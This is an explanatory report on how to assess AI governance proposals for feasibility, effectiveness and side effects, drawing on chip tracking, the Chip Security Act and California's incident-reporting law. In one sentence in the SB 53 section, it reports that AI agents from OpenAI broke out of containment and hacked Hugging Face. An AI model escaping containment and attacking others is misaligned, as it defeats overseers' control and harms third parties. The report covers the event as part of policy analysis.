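# Assessing AI governance proposals: feasibility, effectiveness and side effects

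## What an AI governance proposal is and what assessing one means

An AI governance proposal is a suggested law, rule, treaty or company commitment meant to change how people develop or use artificial intelligence. Some proposals would require companies to get a licence before they train a powerful model. Others would send outside auditors into AI companies, require developers to report serious incidents, or have a government keep a register of the most capable models. An assessment, which researchers also call a deep dive, is a detailed study of whether anyone could carry out a particular proposal, how far it would reduce the harm it targets, what it would cost and what else it would change.

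Many proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their developers need huge amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Compute on that scale comes from specialised chips that only a few companies design, which makes chips convenient to regulate. The United States already regulates them through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or send certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs these controls. Since 2022 they have restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure could be very different, since researchers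 can only extrapolate from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have found.

One suggested remedy is to track the chips, either by registering them and recording each change of owner or by location verification, which means confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. A think tank assessed the registration version in April 2024. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would instead make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). By December 2026 the annual US defence bill included language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

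### From idea to enforcement

People use the word "proposal" for anything from a line in an open letter to a bill awaiting signature. A proposal that reaches enforcement passes through five stages: idea, specified design, draft text, adopted rule and enforcement. At each stage, someone has to settle questions that the previous one left open. Incident reporting in California shows how many of these questions there are.

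One general idea for governing AI is that developers should tell the government when something goes badly wrong. A specified design has to settle which developers must report, what counts as badly wrong, which office takes the reports, how soon they are due and what happens to a company that doesn't report. A group of AI experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom did part of this work. They recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The recommendation was not binding and only outlined this division of labour.

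Draft text followed in July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, amendments to Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that drew on the group's recommendations and would require disclosures from the largest AI companies. A draft can still change or fail, and Newsom had already vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

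Adoption left many questions open. More than a year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still working through in *Trust but Verify* which companies such policies should cover, how detailed a company's published safety framework should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. By then, AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener thought Newsom should have gone with the original bill. In November the governor's office released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

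An assessment of the one-sentence idea in 2024 could not have covered the threshold that decided the Hugging Face case, because the idea did not include one. A favourable verdict on "incident reporting" therefore applies to a particular law only as far as the details match. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the same sentence now has at least three legal versions. Chip tracking raises the same problem. Rehman, who writes that she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee text of March 2026 lists about four kinds of security mechanism and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department.

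### The gap that Convergence Analysis described

Much of the public discussion stays at the first stage. In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, which introduced a non-profit think tank meant to work on this problem, Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) wrote that there had been "dozens of public calls to action" for AI policies, and that many of the policies lacked detailed analysis of their feasibility, effectiveness or negative externalities. They said that a policymaker or chief executive who wanted an informed view had to work through dozens of scattered sources over many weeks, and that people who did this ended up with different vocabularies and priorities, which made it hard to agree on which proposals were best.

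Kristoffersson and Cheng did not count how many proposals included analysis and how many did not, and they were launching a programme to fill the gap they described, so their claim is best taken as a practitioner's judgement. *Advanced AI Governance*, a long literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, provides some outside support, with a similar remark that researchers had produced more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

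As a remedy, Convergence Analysis planned a series of reports, each on one upcoming proposal, such as chip registration or incident reporting databases. Each report was to cover the geopolitical context and assess the proposal's feasibility, effectiveness at reducing risk, and negative externalities. According to the organization's *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the first report, on chip registration, came out in April 2024, and one on national registries of AI models followed in October. The review does not list a report on incident databases among that year's outputs.

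### Feasibility, effectiveness, side effects and baseline

The three criteria are older than AI policy, and people do not always mean the same thing by them. Feasibility is whether anyone can carry out a proposal. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines it, in a list of questions for policy analysts, as the likelihood that a policy "can be successfully adopted and implemented". Adoption and implementation can fail for unrelated reasons, so it helps to divide feasibility into four parts. *PPA 670 Policy Analysis*, course notes from California State University, Long Beach, defines all four in plain language.

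- Technical feasibility is whether the necessary technology exists or is readily available. The notes give the example of a breath analyser in every car that would stop a drunk driver from starting it, a device that was neither cheap nor widespread when the notes were written.
- Legal feasibility is whether current law permits the proposal, or whether a legislature would first have to amend or enact a statute.
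- Administrative feasibility is whether the responsible agency has the authority, staff, skills and money, and whether its managers and field staff are committed to the job.
- Political feasibility is whether the proposal is acceptable to those with the power to block it.

The course notes list legality under politics. It should be a separate category because a proposal can be lawful or popular without being both.

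Calling a proposal "feasible" tells a reader very little unless the kind of feasibility is specified, and the debate over chip tracking shows how easily the kinds are confused. In its April 2024 summary, Convergence Analysis treated feasibility as how likely the US government was to pass a registration policy, which is mostly a political question. Two years later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, raised an engineering objection when it called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The industry may be divided on the engineering. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster said that people from Nvidia, the dominant AI chip designer and a member of the association,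 had told him privately that they could do it. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm. Neither the association nor Foster was addressing the political question that Convergence Analysis had asked.

Effectiveness is how far a proposal would reduce the harm it targets, compared with a baseline of what would happen without it. In the official EU guidance, the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the baseline is a scenario of no policy change that runs forward in time, with all relevant existing policies still in force and expected social, economic and technological developments included. The guidance advises against using the present situation as the baseline. The CSULB notes do so when they measure a policy by how far it would cut teenage drivers' accidents below current levels.

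An example about cars in the toolbox shows why. Suppose total emissions today are 100 and a rule makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people keep driving the same distance, emissions fall to about 90. If total mileage would have grown by 20% anyway, emissions would have reached 120 without the rule, and with it they reach 120 × 0.9 = 108. That is 8 more than today, which makes the rule look like a failure, but 12 less than the baseline of 120. A government needs to know both that the rule worked and that it was too weak to meet a target of lower emissions.

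The baseline for chip tracking includes the enforcement that BIS already does. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that BIS looks for smuggling with trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and checks on overseas buyers. These methods catch some smugglers, so the effect of tracking is only the additional smuggling it would catch or deter. The Commission's analysts may also include proposals that lawmakers have not yet adopted in a baseline. In late 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for the same defence bill. An assessor has to decide whether the other two belong in the baseline, and that choice may change the estimated benefit.

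A side effect is an unintended consequence. It can be positive or negative, and analysts using the CDC list look for both. A negative externality is a side effect that harms people outside the regulated relationship. The nearest term in the EU toolbox is indirect costs, which fall on consumers, government agencies, firms in related markets or other countries that the rule does not target, usually through changes in price, availability or quality. If Nvidia had to pay engineers to build a tracking system, that would be a direct compliance cost. If a hospital abroad then paid more for computing because chips had become more expensive, that would be an externality. Convergence Analysis used "externalities" more loosely in its chip report to cover the policy's impact on innovation and competitiveness, though part of any such loss would fall on the chip companies themselves.

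Judgements on all these points depend on assumptions, meaning things that must be true for a proposal to work, stated or not. For example, a chip register reduces smuggling only if somebody notices when a registered chip has left its recorded location.

### Assessments and the documents they resemble

A literature review collects what others have written, often on dozens of proposals at once, and need not judge any of them, though its length and subject can make it look like an assessment. *Advanced AI Governance*, for example, states that it aims to organise and list sources by topic without going into the details of each, and that including a work does not mean endorsing it. Such a review is useful for finding out whether anyone has studied a proposal.

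CSET's work on location verification is a recent example of an assessment. Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen sorted the available methods into five categories and judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the remaining methods with the number of diverted chips they would detect. They made a recommendation to BIS and reported serious limitations in the method they favoured.

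An advocacy paper may also contain a recommendation and much of the same evidence, but its authors have settled on the conclusion beforehand and selected the evidence to persuade. In practice the distinction is often unclear. The summary of the chip registration report opens with a mission to contribute to "the passing of critical & foundational governance policies", and the impact review presents it as a success that a related registry proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee, although the committee took it no further. An organisation with that aim can still assess a policy honestly, and the summary does report drawbacks, including likely pushback from US allies. It helps to check whether the authors looked for ways the proposal could fail, and how much space they gave to what they found.

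Many governments also require an impact assessment, a formal study of costs, benefits and alternatives, before they make a rule. Under the EU toolbox, every impact assessment must cover what the policy options would do, whom they would affect and how they compare. Comparison is also central in Britain. *Types of assessment which may be required under the Better Regulation Framework* includes among its standard forms the options assessment, which compares different solutions to a problem. A think tank assessing a single proposal may not compare it with alternatives.

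The two also differ in when they appear. The European Commission's *Impact assessments* explains that the Commission publishes its impact assessment reports with its proposals and sends them to the Parliament and the Council. A suggestion in an open letter or a think-tank report gets no such study unless officials take it up, and by then those officials have usually done much of the design. When the Commission skips the impact assessment for lack of time, its staff instead publish a working document up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal.

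## Why many proposals are never analysed in detail

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI governance proposals lack detailed analysis. The evidence is examples and complaints, including some from people who want much more regulation and people who want less.

### The evidence for a gap

The most concrete evidence is a list of eleven policies that Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, drew up in 2025 for his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He called them "orphaned" because, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out properly or was promoting them to people who could adopt them.

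One of the eleven is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share most of the profits from a transformative AI system with the rest of humanity. GovAI, a research organisation, proposed it in 2020 and suggested profit brackets, similar to tax brackets. According to Green-Lowe, nobody then wrote the wording that a company would put in its charter or bylaws, or tried to persuade a particular company to adopt it. Another is compulsory insurance for frontier developers. CAIP never found a satisfactory answer to how much cover the law should require. Green-Lowe's list of missing details also includes the size of the deductible, the harms that a policy would have to cover and the reinsurance that insurers would need to keep one enormous claim from bankrupting them.

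Compute monitoring, which includes chip tracking, is also on the list. A 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit had examined how often inspections would be needed, but Green-Lowe thought much work remained on who would carry them out, what the penalties would be and who would pay for the new hardware. He knew of several papers that discussed possible chip features in the abstract, but none that gave concrete estimates of time and cost.

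The windfall clause mostly needs a lawyer to draft it, whereas the insurance idea needs the kind of analysis an assessment provides. Green-Lowe chose his examples to argue for moving money from research to advocacy, and he asked readers to tell him about work he had overlooked.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Ansari (2026) writes that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists produce almost all the literature on governing AI through hardware. He says they invoke metering or "hardware kill switches" without assessing whether anyone could build them, at what cost, how soon and against which attackers. His paper rests on this premise, but he offers no tally to support it. The claim may be too strong, because his own ratings of 20 mechanisms draw on earlier work that did take up some of these questions. He cites, for example, an estimate by Aarne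 and co-authors that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip metering, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years.

Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* described chip registration in 2024 as "widely discussed, but little researched", particularly on feasibility and precedents. Opponents of regulation had made similar complaints about other proposals. In 2023, *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said that calls for a federal AI agency, for licensing and for an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate often lacked concrete details about both the problem and the mechanism. The institute acknowledged that critics of these proposals could also lack detail. Each source had a reason to make the complaint, since Ansari and Convergence Analysis were introducing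 work meant to fill the gap and the institute wanted a higher bar for new rules. But their interests differ enough that their agreement is some evidence that the complaint is right.

The closest thing to a count of proposals comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 submissions. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), IFP staff used AI to sort through them, picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 194 concerned export controls, and some called for geolocation features on chips. IFP sorted the recommendations by topic and by the government office they addressed, but did not rate how much detail or analysis lay behind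 them, so the figures show very little about how well the ideas have been worked out.

Such a rating would not be expensive. In *Shallow Review of AI Governance*, Ware asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for $23,500 to grade 30 to 50 governance mechanisms on technical feasibility and on whether institutions could operate them. Three weeks before the deadline in January 2026, he had raised nothing. Donors may have doubted Ware more than the idea, since he was new to the field and had never run such a study.

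Researchers have measured related things that are easily confused with the lack of detailed analysis of proposals. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review that used public records to check whether 45 federal AI requirements had been implemented, and could confirm this for fewer than 40% of them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score the policies of eight jurisdictions on what they provide on paper. Both concern rules that governments have already adopted. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, do cover proposals, and their software can compare hundreds of them. It scores how strongly a text emphasises goals such as national security or civil rights. By design, it does not assess whether the policy would work.

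### Divided knowledge and academic careers

Assessing a chip-tracking law requires knowledge of chip design, export law, the daily work of BIS and the likely reaction of allied governments. Few people know all of this. Policy specialists may lack the technical knowledge, and Ansari notes that engineers who write about hardware security rarely consider governance.

Official texts have the same weakness. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed AI laws and policy documents from the EU, the US and China. In every area they examined, they found requirements that depended on tools researchers had not yet built. For instance, both the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order required developers to tell the government about very large models, but officials had no technical method for verifying whether someone was training one. Reuel and colleagues also point to a shortage of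 technical staff in government, and they cite Guha and co-authors' warning that such gaps could make regulation counterproductive.

Some of the necessary knowledge is hard to find in any literature. When CAIP circulated a model bill, people kept asking which Cabinet department would run the proposed new office. CAIP's staff studied the organisation charts of three departments and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an obvious candidate. They learned that NIST was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. Green-Lowe doubted that they would have found this in a literature review.

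Academics have little professional reason to collect the information that a detailed analysis needs. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews with researchers who build AI systems for partners such as community organisations. One interviewee complained that computer science rewards publishing many papers. Another had disguised field work as an "applications" section early in their career to improve a paper's chances of acceptance. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), on research into online trust and safety, describes intellectual contribution as the main incentive in universities, whereas government researchers succeed when institutions use their evidence. Both papers concern neighbouring fields, but a feasibility study of a licensing law takes months and would probably also be hard to publish, since it may contain nothing a reviewer would call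 novel.

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe also blames the main donors concerned with extreme risks from AI. He argues that they employ mostly academic researchers, who undervalue political work, and that they judge grant applications too informally. CAIP had failed to win money from most of these donors, so he had a stake in the argument. His argument also explains a shortage of advocacy better than a shortage of assessments, because assessments are research, which donors who favour researchers should be inclined to fund.

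### Limits on lobbying by charities

US tax law gives think tanks another reason to keep their proposals general. Donations to charities pay for most of the research, and charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Since a 1976 reform, eligible charities have been able to choose a limit based on spending. According to Tax Notes, they may spend up to a certain percentage of their budget on influencing legislation, and the percentage declines as the budget grows. The cost of research and preparation for lobbying counts towards the limit, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). Under Treasury regulations (eCFR), a message to the general public counts as grass-roots lobbying only if, among other conditions, it refers to specific legislation, so a cautious charity can avoid that category by never naming a bill.

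But the law does not require so much caution. The definition of lobbying in Justia's *Sec. 4911* excludes "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" and some technical advice to government. The analysis may even take a side if it presents the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends that non-profits use the exception to do more advocacy while recording less of it as lobbying.

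A charity that met the conditions on content and distribution could therefore publish a detailed assessment of the Chip Security Act and reach a firm verdict without using up its lobbying allowance. It would have to be more careful about drafting an amendment and taking it to congressional offices. The limits may help explain why so few groups draft bills, but they are a poor reason for not assessing bills. Green-Lowe, who ran a group that did both kinds of work, thought the rules left plenty of room for firm opinions and that research organisations were too timid to use it.

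### The speed of AI

Even a willing assessor may be working from old evidence. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the AI models that academic papers tested with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on a capability index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released in the same year. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers did not give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. In the 746 papers that did give one, the gap was only 3.52 points. On either figure, an assessor who used this literature to set a licensing threshold would be relying on evidence about weaker models than those the licence was for. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, add that researchers now publish so fast,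 and with such weak standards for repeating results, that policymakers struggle to build on the findings.

Carvão and colleagues connect the speed of AI to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still intervene but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and change is expensive. Assessors have the same problem, because they have the most influence over a proposal when they have the least evidence about it.

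A detailed proposal also goes out of date sooner than a vague one. Green-Lowe's example of proper specificity was that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect annual reports on the location of all H100 and A100 chips. Nvidia now sells newer and faster chips, so that proposal already needs revision, while "register advanced chips" does not. A change of government can have the same effect. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that Reuel and colleagues had examined in 2024.

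### Useful vagueness and late official analysis

Some authors may leave out the details on purpose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute observed that many of the values in AI policy documents, such as testing systems before deployment and keeping humans in control, are uncontroversial, and that the difficulty lies in the details. A company that would accept light licensing rules and a campaigner who wants strict ones can both sign a letter calling for "licensing". If the letter specified who needs a licence and who can refuse to grant one, at least one of them would have a reason not to sign.

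That is a plausible mechanism, but direct evidence of it is scarce because people rarely admit to being vague. The head of one think tank has described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had already signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risks because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. The think tank declined to sign and sent its own version. The vagueness in this case was about the risks, and the drafters were at least as worried about their readers as about their allies.

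Governments employ people who could do the missing analysis, but they usually start only after officials have taken up an idea. The European Commission's impact assessments begin at that stage, and so does the analysis that US agencies are supposed to do when they write rules, under Executive Order 12866, from 1993, and a budget office document called Circular A-4. The institute reduces the US procedure to four steps: demonstrate a problem, define the desired outcome, list alternative solutions and rank them. It adds that agencies follow the procedure inconsistently, and it argues that Congress should apply the same principles to legislation. Because this work starts late, somebody outside government usually has to supply the detail first. When a reader asked Green-Lowe whether any organisation specialised in turning general proposals into draft legislation, he said he knew of none.

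### Whether the gap is a fault

Green-Lowe thought the field had its priorities backwards. He used websites, job titles and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He wanted many of the researchers to move into advocacy, and the rest to draft bills, contracts and treaties or at least write more specific papers.

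The estimate is rough. Green-Lowe made what he called snap judgements about whom to count and did not publish the list of names. He left out people who oppose AI regulation, so the ratio describes only one side of the debate. He also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

One reader objected that the field ought to propose far more policies than it drafts. The reader argued that a few policies probably account for most of the benefit and that some that look promising will turn out to be impractical or harmful, so a good pipeline filters ideas at every stage. The reader then applied this filter to the eleven orphaned proposals in self-described "hot takes". Three, including compute monitoring, seemed robustly good, as did the windfall clause, though it was not urgent. For several others, including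 insurance, the reader could not easily tell whether the policy would do good or harm.

Green-Lowe replied that he objected to the field spending five or ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting them, because an idea should be quick to produce and a draft is hard work. He had no objection to there being five or ten times as many ideas as drafts.

The two positions are compatible. Suppose an idea takes a day to sketch and a bill takes 20 days to draft. A field that drafts one bill for every ten ideas spends 10 days on ideas and 20 on drafting, so two thirds of its time goes into drafts even though it abandons nine ideas out of ten. The remaining disagreement is about how people spend their time. Green-Lowe's headcount cannot settle that because his category of researchers includes policy analysts, some of whom write detailed assessments, and he did not separate them from people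 who write general papers.

The case for filtering also has a weakness, since an idea has been filtered out only if somebody examined and rejected it. Green-Lowe mentions no such rejection of the windfall clause, only five years in which nobody took the next step. It is also hard to filter proposals from a one-sentence description, as the reader's quick verdicts show. The reader doubted insurance because insured developers might take more risks, but that depends largely on the deductible and the exclusions, which nobody had settled. Filtering proposals early would require at least a rough design of each.

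Green-Lowe's remedy has a different problem, which is that drafting a bill doesn't show whether it would work. Drafting forces choices, as CAIP found when it had to pick a department, but a bill can name the department, the deadline and the penalty and still fail to reduce any harm. Green-Lowe put little value on checking for this. He ranked work by how close it came to changing AI companies' incentives, and placed studies of a proposal's likely impact below drafting. Because the country had fewer than 60 advocates, he was not sure that anyone should write such studies full time. He also argued that whether a policy passes depends more on the news and the strength of a coalition than on the policy's exact quality.

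If he is right about that, assessing drafts early matters more, since a flawed bill that happens to be ready at the right moment may become law. More study might not have caught the problem with California's reporting threshold, and people can also call for study to delay a rule. But a legislator needs better grounds for a vote than a researcher needs for choosing a topic. The reader's one-line approval of compute monitoring was enough to justify looking into the idea further in 2025, but it would have been a poor basis for voting on the Chip Security Act a year later.

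## Making a proposal specific enough to assess

An assessment starts with describing the proposal in enough detail that someone could try to carry it out. "Track AI chips" could mean a register in Washington, inspectors who count servers in Malaysia, or chips that report their location. Where a proposal leaves something open, the assessor has to choose a plausible answer and state that it is an assumption.

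### What a specification contains

Eight questions cover most of what an assessor needs. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the chip-tracking bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, answers the first five.

- Who must act? The Secretary of Commerce has to impose the requirement, and companies that export advanced chips have to meet it.
- What must they do? They must fit each chip with a mechanism that verifies its location before it goes abroad or changes hands there. They must also tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone has tampered with it.
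- Which products does the duty cover? It covers chips and computers in four export-control classes (3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z), plus close equivalents.
- By when? Both duties start within 180 days of the act becoming law.
- Under which authority? The act would itself oblige Commerce to make the rules, and it ties the reporting duty to licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.
- Who checks? Commerce "may" verify where chips are and keep a record of their users, but it doesn't have to.
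- What is the penalty? The text does not name one.
- Who pays for enforcement? The text provides no money.

An advocate can support the bill despite these gaps. CAIP endorsed it in 2025, although Green-Lowe wrote that it was not totally clear how the location verification would work. An assessor has to fill the gaps, for example by assuming that the penalties in the 2018 act apply and that BIS gets no extra staff. Green-Lowe's model of a specific proposal was *An Early Warning System for AI*, from the Federation of American Scientists. It has no legislative text, but it gives a budget, a staff estimate, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of its work.

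Trying to answer the eight questions often uncovers problems. When CAIP asked "Who must act?", it turned to NIST, but the standards agency turned out not to want an enforcement role, so CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Four senators had left the same question open in an April 2024 framework on extreme AI risks, which allowed for a new coordinating body, an existing agency or a new agency. One of them, Mitt Romney, proposed a bill that December that chose a new office in Commerce, as CAIP had. An assessor can look up an existing agency's staff and record but has to guess at both for a new office.

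In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. One clause would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the clause's wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The exact wording could decide whether the bill improves safety at all. If the clause overrode laws such as California's SB 53, an assessor would have to subtract the benefits of those laws from those of the federal bill, and the result could be negative.

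### The baseline and the causal chain

Once the duties are clear, the assessor has to describe what would happen without them. For chip tracking, this baseline keeps changing. In November 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the department had issued an interim final rule on chip exports, so a baseline from October was already out of date. Congress may change it again through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the two other chip bills in the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If the government would otherwise have allowed some of those sales, the ban would give Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle, and there would be more smuggling for tracking to detect. Since the three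 bills are now in the same package, the most useful baseline for the tracking provision is probably the same defence bill without it.

The next step is to set out how the duty is supposed to lead to less harm. For chip tracking, the chain has at least six links:

1. Commerce writes a rule that companies can follow.
2. Companies adopt a method of checking on their chips.
3. The method reveals that a chip has gone missing.
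4. The company tells BIS.
5. BIS investigates in time to do something useful, such as stopping the next shipment to the same buyer.
6. Smugglers deliver fewer chips, and the developers who wanted them cannot get the computing power elsewhere.

If each of the six links in a chain like this has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a chance of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a proposal can seem sensible at every step and still have only about an even chance of working.

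Each link also depends on assumptions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies several in the version of tracking where a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The third link assumes that chips can connect to the outside world, but many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no external connection. It also assumes that a chip that sends no signal is suspicious, but large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The network of trusted servers did not yet exist. The sixth link assumes that buyers need the physical chips, but a Chinese developer could rent computing power from an American cloud company instead. A chip could also be in Singapore, where it is licensed to be, and still do work for a Chinese military contractor.

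The May text of the bill requires location verification using techniques "that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which assumes that at least one technique will be ready on that day. If none is, it is hard to say what companies would have to do.

### CSET's method for finding assumptions

It is easy to overlook an assumption that everyone in a debate accepts. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a CSET report, offer a systematic way to find them. They first break a proposal into four parts: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Then they ask three questions about the parts and how they fit together:

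1. Which risks matter enough to reduce, and who should be mainly responsible for overseeing frontier models?
2. Who gets which tasks, and are they able to carry them out?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's objectives?

A proposal's assumptions are the answers it needs to these questions in order to work. If a proposal would have outside auditors examine frontier models, for example, the answer it needs to the second question is that enough competent auditors exist and that companies will give them access. Narayanan and colleagues divide the third question into which techniques must be effective, which processes or frameworks must be in place, and which information or actions must be useful.

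They applied the method to five American proposals from different kinds of author:

- *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, the company's description in October 2023 of its own safety measures.
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which three civil society groups published in August 2023 and which concentrates on consumer protection and competition.
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 preprint in which 24 scholars proposed safety standards, disclosure to regulators and, for the riskiest models, licences.
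- SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.
- The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, the senators' document of April 2024.

Narayanan and colleagues called an assumption shared if at least two of the five proposals made it. All five relied on risk management frameworks or standards, on information passing between developers, users and government, and on disclosures by AI companies. Four assumed that government had enough talent for technical work such as setting standards, four that outside auditors had the capacity and access to do their job, and four that developers could turn general guidance into practice.

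The proposals had much less in common in their techniques. Preventing model theft, watermarking AI output, tracing harms to their source and monitoring compute use each appeared in only two or three proposals. The exception was identifying risks before they cause harm, which four proposals relied on.

Two proposals also made assumptions that none of the others did. OpenAI's proposal put most of its safeguards at release, which implies that release is the best stage to manage risk. SB 1047 assumed that developers could completely shut down a model and that companies renting out compute could completely cut off a customer.

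Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakers invest in what several proposals need. Better channels for sharing information, for instance, would help whichever of the five became law. But four of the proposals depend on auditors, so having too few auditors, or auditors who aren't independent enough, would weaken all four. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found problems with auditors' independence and with vague audit standards, and they add that several policies at once could overload the same auditors.

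The method identifies assumptions but does not test them, and agreement between proposals is weak evidence that an assumption is true. These five proposals came from people who moved in overlapping circles in 2023 and 2024 and could easily have shared the same mistake. The counts also depend on how the analysts read each text, and a proposal that did not mention an assumption may still have depended on it. Narayanan and colleagues left out when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events. Anyone assessing a bill should include it, since deadlines are among the most disputed parts of the Chip Security Act.

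An appendix to the report sorts assumptions into four kinds, which helps in deciding how to check them. For chip tracking, a factual assumption is that smuggling is large enough to matter. A capacity assumption is that BIS has the staff to follow up reports, and a mechanism assumption is that the chosen method detects missing chips. The assumption that the United States ought to decide where the chips go is normative, so data cannot settle it.

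### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version in May 2025 with the same 180-day duty. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The main differences, based partly on the passages that Rehman quotes from the committee text, are these:

| | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee version |
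|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Four export-control classes and close equivalents | Probably only data-centre products in such classes |
| What companies must be able to show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, company attestations, signals to a trusted server, or another method Commerce accepts |
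| Start of the basic duty | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Trigger for a report to BIS | The company has credible information about diversion or tampering | The mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Start of the reporting duty | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study |

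The entry on covered chips is an inference. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* and a text that Huizenga offered in June 2026 both limit the law to data-centre products, so the committee version between them very likely did too. A narrower scope means fewer chips to check and lower costs, but the assessor must then ask whether smugglers could switch to products outside it. Sellers might also have escaped the July draft by changing a label, because it covered products "marketed" for AI data centres. The June text covers those "designed or marketed" for data centres.

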